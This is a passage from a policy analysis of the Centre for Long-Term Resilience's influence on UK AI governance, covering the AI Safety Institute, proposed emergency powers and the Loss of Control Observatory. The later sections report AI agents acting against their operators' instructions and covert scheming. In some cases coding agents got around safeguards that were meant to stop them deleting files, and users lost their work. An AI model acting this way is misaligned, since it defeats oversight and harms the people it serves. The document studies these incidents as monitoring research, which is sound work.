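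The narrow scope was deliberate. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, British officials pointed out that governments were already discussing other AI problems elsewhere, for example through the G7. *After the Summit* (2023), a University of Southampton paper, adds that no other forum seemed likely to produce a shared understanding of long-term risks soon, and that Bletchley did not obviously hold back work on nearer-term risks. This is a reasonable defence of holding one specialised meeting, but a weaker answer to Mittelstadt's point about regulation, because Britain had no new law on present harms under way for the summit to complement.

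On the main points, CLTR's published views were closer to the critics' than to the government's. In the August paper, CLTR and CETaS described present harms as "largely unaddressed" and warned against letting commercial interests dominate global policy. They differed from Mittelstadt mainly in also wanting special measures for frontier models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs the Cambridge research programme where Whittlestone used to be deputy director, held a similar middle position, arguing that extreme risks must not distract from bias and misinformation.

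A critic could fairly reply that CLTR had helped create the imbalance Whittlestone complained about. CLTR's purpose was to get governments to take extreme risks seriously, and she had mostly worked on those risks herself. She may also have emphasised different things in private with officials than she did to a magazine.

The timing suggests that CLTR had little say over the summit's original scope. The government published its five objectives on 4 September, after the briefing paper was out, and none of them mentioned existing harms. By November the programme included election disinformation and inequality. Kak welcomed the change but thought it had come late. Whittlestone had wanted this change. However, Vice President Kamala Harris told reporters at the summit that the United States had insisted on attention to "the full spectrum of risk", and her government had far more power than CLTR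 to change the agenda.

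## The AI Safety Institute since its launch: advice, public money and funders' judgements

CLTR's dealings with the government are easier to document after Bletchley than before it. In 2024 CLTR was advising the department that housed the AI Safety Institute and meeting its ministers. By 2026 the institute was also funding some of CLTR's research.

### Advice to DSIT in 2024

On 7 February 2024 CLTR responded to the government's update on AI regulation. CLTR warned against regulating too slowly, but Rishi Sunak's government kept to its voluntary approach and left office that July without proposing an AI law.

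That spring CLTR finished a policy brief for DSIT on risk governance at frontier AI companies, which covers questions such as who in a company must look for dangers and who can stop a release. According to its list of work for March to May 2024, CLTR wanted the brief to inform future regulation and improve what companies were already doing. It was also advising policy teams "across DSIT" on several aspects of frontier AI regulation. Before the Seoul summit, which followed Bletchley, it took part in a roundtable on AI safety with Michelle Donelan and a junior minister, Saqib Bhatti.

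This account is more specific than the evidence of access from 2023, because it names the department, the ministers and the subjects. But it comes from CLTR, which did not say what DSIT changed as a result. The advice on regulation also went to DSIT's policy teams, while the institute's job was to test models, so CLTR could have been very useful to those teams without affecting the institute.

CLTR also worked on incident reporting that spring. In evidence to a House of Commons inquiry into the government's own use of AI, it recommended clearer responsibilities and a system for reporting incidents, and it was drafting wider proposals. Under such a system, if one hospital's AI failed, officials should hear about it in time to warn other hospitals using the same AI. Ministers took up a similar idea more than two years later, in October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps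 up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. It had not yet decided who would have to report what.

CLTR also briefed Labour, then in opposition, on how a government should organise its risk management. It recommended a version of the "three lines" model, in which the people doing the work manage its risks, a separate team checks them, and independent auditors check both. The briefing shows that CLTR was making contacts in the party that won the election that July, but it was about risk in general, so it isn't evidence that CLTR shaped Labour's plans for AI.

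### Emergency powers

CLTR made its most specific request since Bletchley in *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published on 25 September 2025 according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker. CLTR thought the government lacked the powers to deal with a disaster involving AI, such as a terrorist attack or the disruption of critical infrastructure. TIME reported that it wanted officials to be able to make technology companies share information in an emergency, and to restrict public access to their models.

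If criminals were using a popular model to attack the electricity grid and its developer was slow to help, officials under a voluntary system could only ask the company for its records and a temporary shutdown. The powers CLTR proposes would let them order both.

CLTR published reports on British leadership in AI governance in December 2025 and on loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight, in February 2026. Loss of control became a pressing political subject that summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute itself all reported AI agents doing things their operators had not intended. The AI minister described these incidents to Parliament on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). The minister also reported the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

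The table compares CLTR's requests with the position on 18 November 2026, when MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on the gaps in British AI law.

| What CLTR asked for | The government's position | Who else wanted something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Under consideration, with no general duty to report | The committee |
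| Power to make companies share information in an emergency | Ministers had proposed powers to inspect AI companies and require tests | The committee, which wanted a legal right of access to models |
| Power to restrict access to a model in an emergency | The committee still listed this kind of power as missing | Labour MP Alex Sobel, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones and the campaign group ControlAI |

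The inspection powers were in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from cyberattacks. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explained that if an energy supplier or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the company, have its models tested and punish it for refusing. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dated the government's AI amendment to 19 October and reported that secondary legislation and a consultation would follow, leaving much of the detail undecided.

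Other politicians wanted to go further. Sobel, backed by 11 MPs and ControlAI, proposed letting ministers switch off data centres or AI systems that threatened a catastrophe, according to TechRound. In September Clement-Jones proposed a similar "kill switch" in the House of Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

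Smith objected that the government had introduced its clause so late that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it, which is a fair complaint about such a broad power. She also worried that more regulation would delay British access to the best models, citing GovAI's finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the European Union. Britain had no frontier AI law that could have caused its delays. However, the figures do suggest that companies will hold models back from a market, and clumsy new powers could give them a reason to do so in Britain.

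A kill switch that closed British data centres would not stop a model running abroad, and the committee noted that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. CLTR's version partly avoids this problem, because ministers would restrict the public's access to a model without needing to find the data centre running it. But people could still run any model whose weights they had already downloaded.

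The case for CLTR's influence is stronger here than for the Taskforce, because CLTR published its proposal a year before the government acted and asked for particular powers. But the summer's incidents gave ministers an obvious reason to act, and MPs, peers and campaigners were also pressing them. As in 2022, before ChatGPT, CLTR had its ideas ready before events made politicians want them. Its report could have influenced the information powers, but no minister or official has said so in a published statement.

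### Whether the institute should have legal powers

The institute still depends on companies' goodwill. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, ministers had earlier considered a bill that would make companies' commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. The think tank thought Britain might eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI as well, and described a debate over whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill.

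In November 2026 the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It called the institute's work "invaluable", but pointed out that because cooperation was voluntary, a company could release a model without letting the institute see it first, or fail to report an incident. If the institute thought a model was dangerous and the company's staff disagreed, the company could still go ahead as planned.

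A law requiring companies to open their models to British testers would fix only part of this, because Parliament cannot overrule US export controls. In June 2026 the United States put such controls on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Britain lost access for three weeks. Coleman and Lawrence wrote in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that the controls cut off the institute too, although it had been one of the few organisations to test Mythos before release.

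Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, inherited this problem. He broke up DSIT, invited the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to attend Cabinet, and set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance to work on AI policy across departments. It is easy to confuse with the 2023 Taskforce, because the government again used the vaccine taskforce as a model and appointed Ollie Ilott, who had directed the 2023 body, to run it. CLTR may have lost some of its contacts in the reorganisation, since the department it had advised no longer exists.

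Burnham's government has not settled on a law for the institute. Narayan (2026) told the committee's chair in September that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his October speech, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and praised the factory inspectorate of 1833. The government of the day created the inspectorate because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them, whereas the institute has plenty of experts but no law to enforce.

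The same month, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI and called on other countries to unite behind that principle, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

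Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for an AI safety law and an oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*), a broader change than giving the institute powers. If ministers agreed, they might give the new powers to another body and leave the institute as a research organisation.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

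The institute funded the Loss of Control Observatory, a CLTR project that looks for real cases of AI systems acting against instructions, according to The Guardian's *Number of AI chatbots ignoring human instructions increasing, study says*. This funding is the clearest sign that the institute trusts CLTR. The amount and terms do not appear to be public.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports the Observatory's results. The CLTR team looked for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers or users do not share. Researchers had mostly studied this in artificial tests, where a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. The team instead collected posts on X in which people shared their conversations with AI systems, as screenshots or links to the original chat.

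They searched for posts that combined the names of AI products with words related to scheming, then screened them and scored each one out of nine for how clearly it showed scheming. They kept those with five points or more and merged reports of the same event. They found 698 incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, or about one in every 260. Some coding agents, for example, got around safeguards meant to stop them deleting files, and users lost important work. The team found no catastrophic incidents.

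Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so more talk about scheming can't easily explain the whole rise. But if many more people started using AI agents over those months, incidents would have increased even if each agent behaved no worse. The count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying a user, so not all 698 cases involved deception. Screenshots are also easy to fake, unlike links to the original chat.

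The grant matters for CLTR's influence because a body full of technical specialists thought CLTR could do useful research for it. It also suggests regular contact between the two, since public grants often require recipients to report on their progress and attend regular meetings. The AI Security Institute says its Challenge Fund has these requirements, though nothing links CLTR's grant to that fund.

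However, the institute was paying CLTR, so it could also have gained some influence over the think tank. A think tank that hopes for another grant has reason to soften its criticism of the institute and to want the institute's budget to grow. The paper contains a mild example of this conflict. Shaffer Shane and his co-authors recommend more investment in the kind of monitoring they had just done, and suggest that governments and AI safety institutes could use the results in an emergency. They may well be right, as they found nobody else tracking such incidents across all models, but CLTR would be an obvious candidate for the money.

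Their method makes the conflict less worrying. It uses public posts and needs no help from governments or AI companies, so a critic with enough time could repeat the search. The size of the grant matters too, because a small sum would hardly affect a think tank that had £3.84 million in the bank in November 2024. The institute or CLTR could settle this by publishing the figure.

### What funders and others have concluded

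CLTR's private funders have published much more praise for its work than evidence of its effects. Founders Pledge praised CLTR's work on defence and biosecurity policy in August 2023, before the summit and the institute's launch, so that praise isn't evidence of what CLTR did for either. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* now has one sentence on CLTR, which says it advises senior officials and produces research that "translates into actionable government strategies". It does not mention the Taskforce, the summit or the institute.

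Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant of £4 million over three years, for CLTR to spend as it saw fit. It also offered to match other donations pound for pound, up to £3 million. If CLTR raised the full £3 million from other donors, it would have £10 million. The only reason Open Philanthropy gave was that the grant fell within two of its focus areas, risks from advanced AI and biosecurity. The grant is a sign of confidence, since a funder would be unlikely to commit that much to a group it thought ineffective. But Open Philanthropy named no policy that CLTR had changed.

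Both funders have an interest in CLTR's success, since they would look careless if a group they had backed achieved nothing. The matching offer also gave CLTR a reason to advertise its achievements, because every pound it raised would bring in another. But funders may see confidential work or speak privately to officials before they decide, so they could know things about CLTR that outsiders don't. Readers can't check this because neither funder has published such evidence about the three bodies.

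CLTR claimed less for its work in spring 2024. It listed briefs, meetings and comments on drafts, including six commentaries for the Cabinet Office on long-term risks, but did not say that any of them had changed a policy.

Parliament has treated CLTR as a source of expertise. James Ginns, then its head of risk management policy, was a witness at the first session of an inquiry into national resilience, according to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023). The invitation shows that MPs and peers thought CLTR worth hearing, but not that its advice was good or that anyone followed it.

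Independent judgements of the institute are easier to find than judgements of CLTR. In the summary of its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributed the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, wrote that the institute was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and took this as a sign of how much others trusted it. Neither they nor Coleman and Lawrence mention CLTR, but all four had little reason to discuss who had advised the institute, because both articles are short and mostly about what Burnham should do next.
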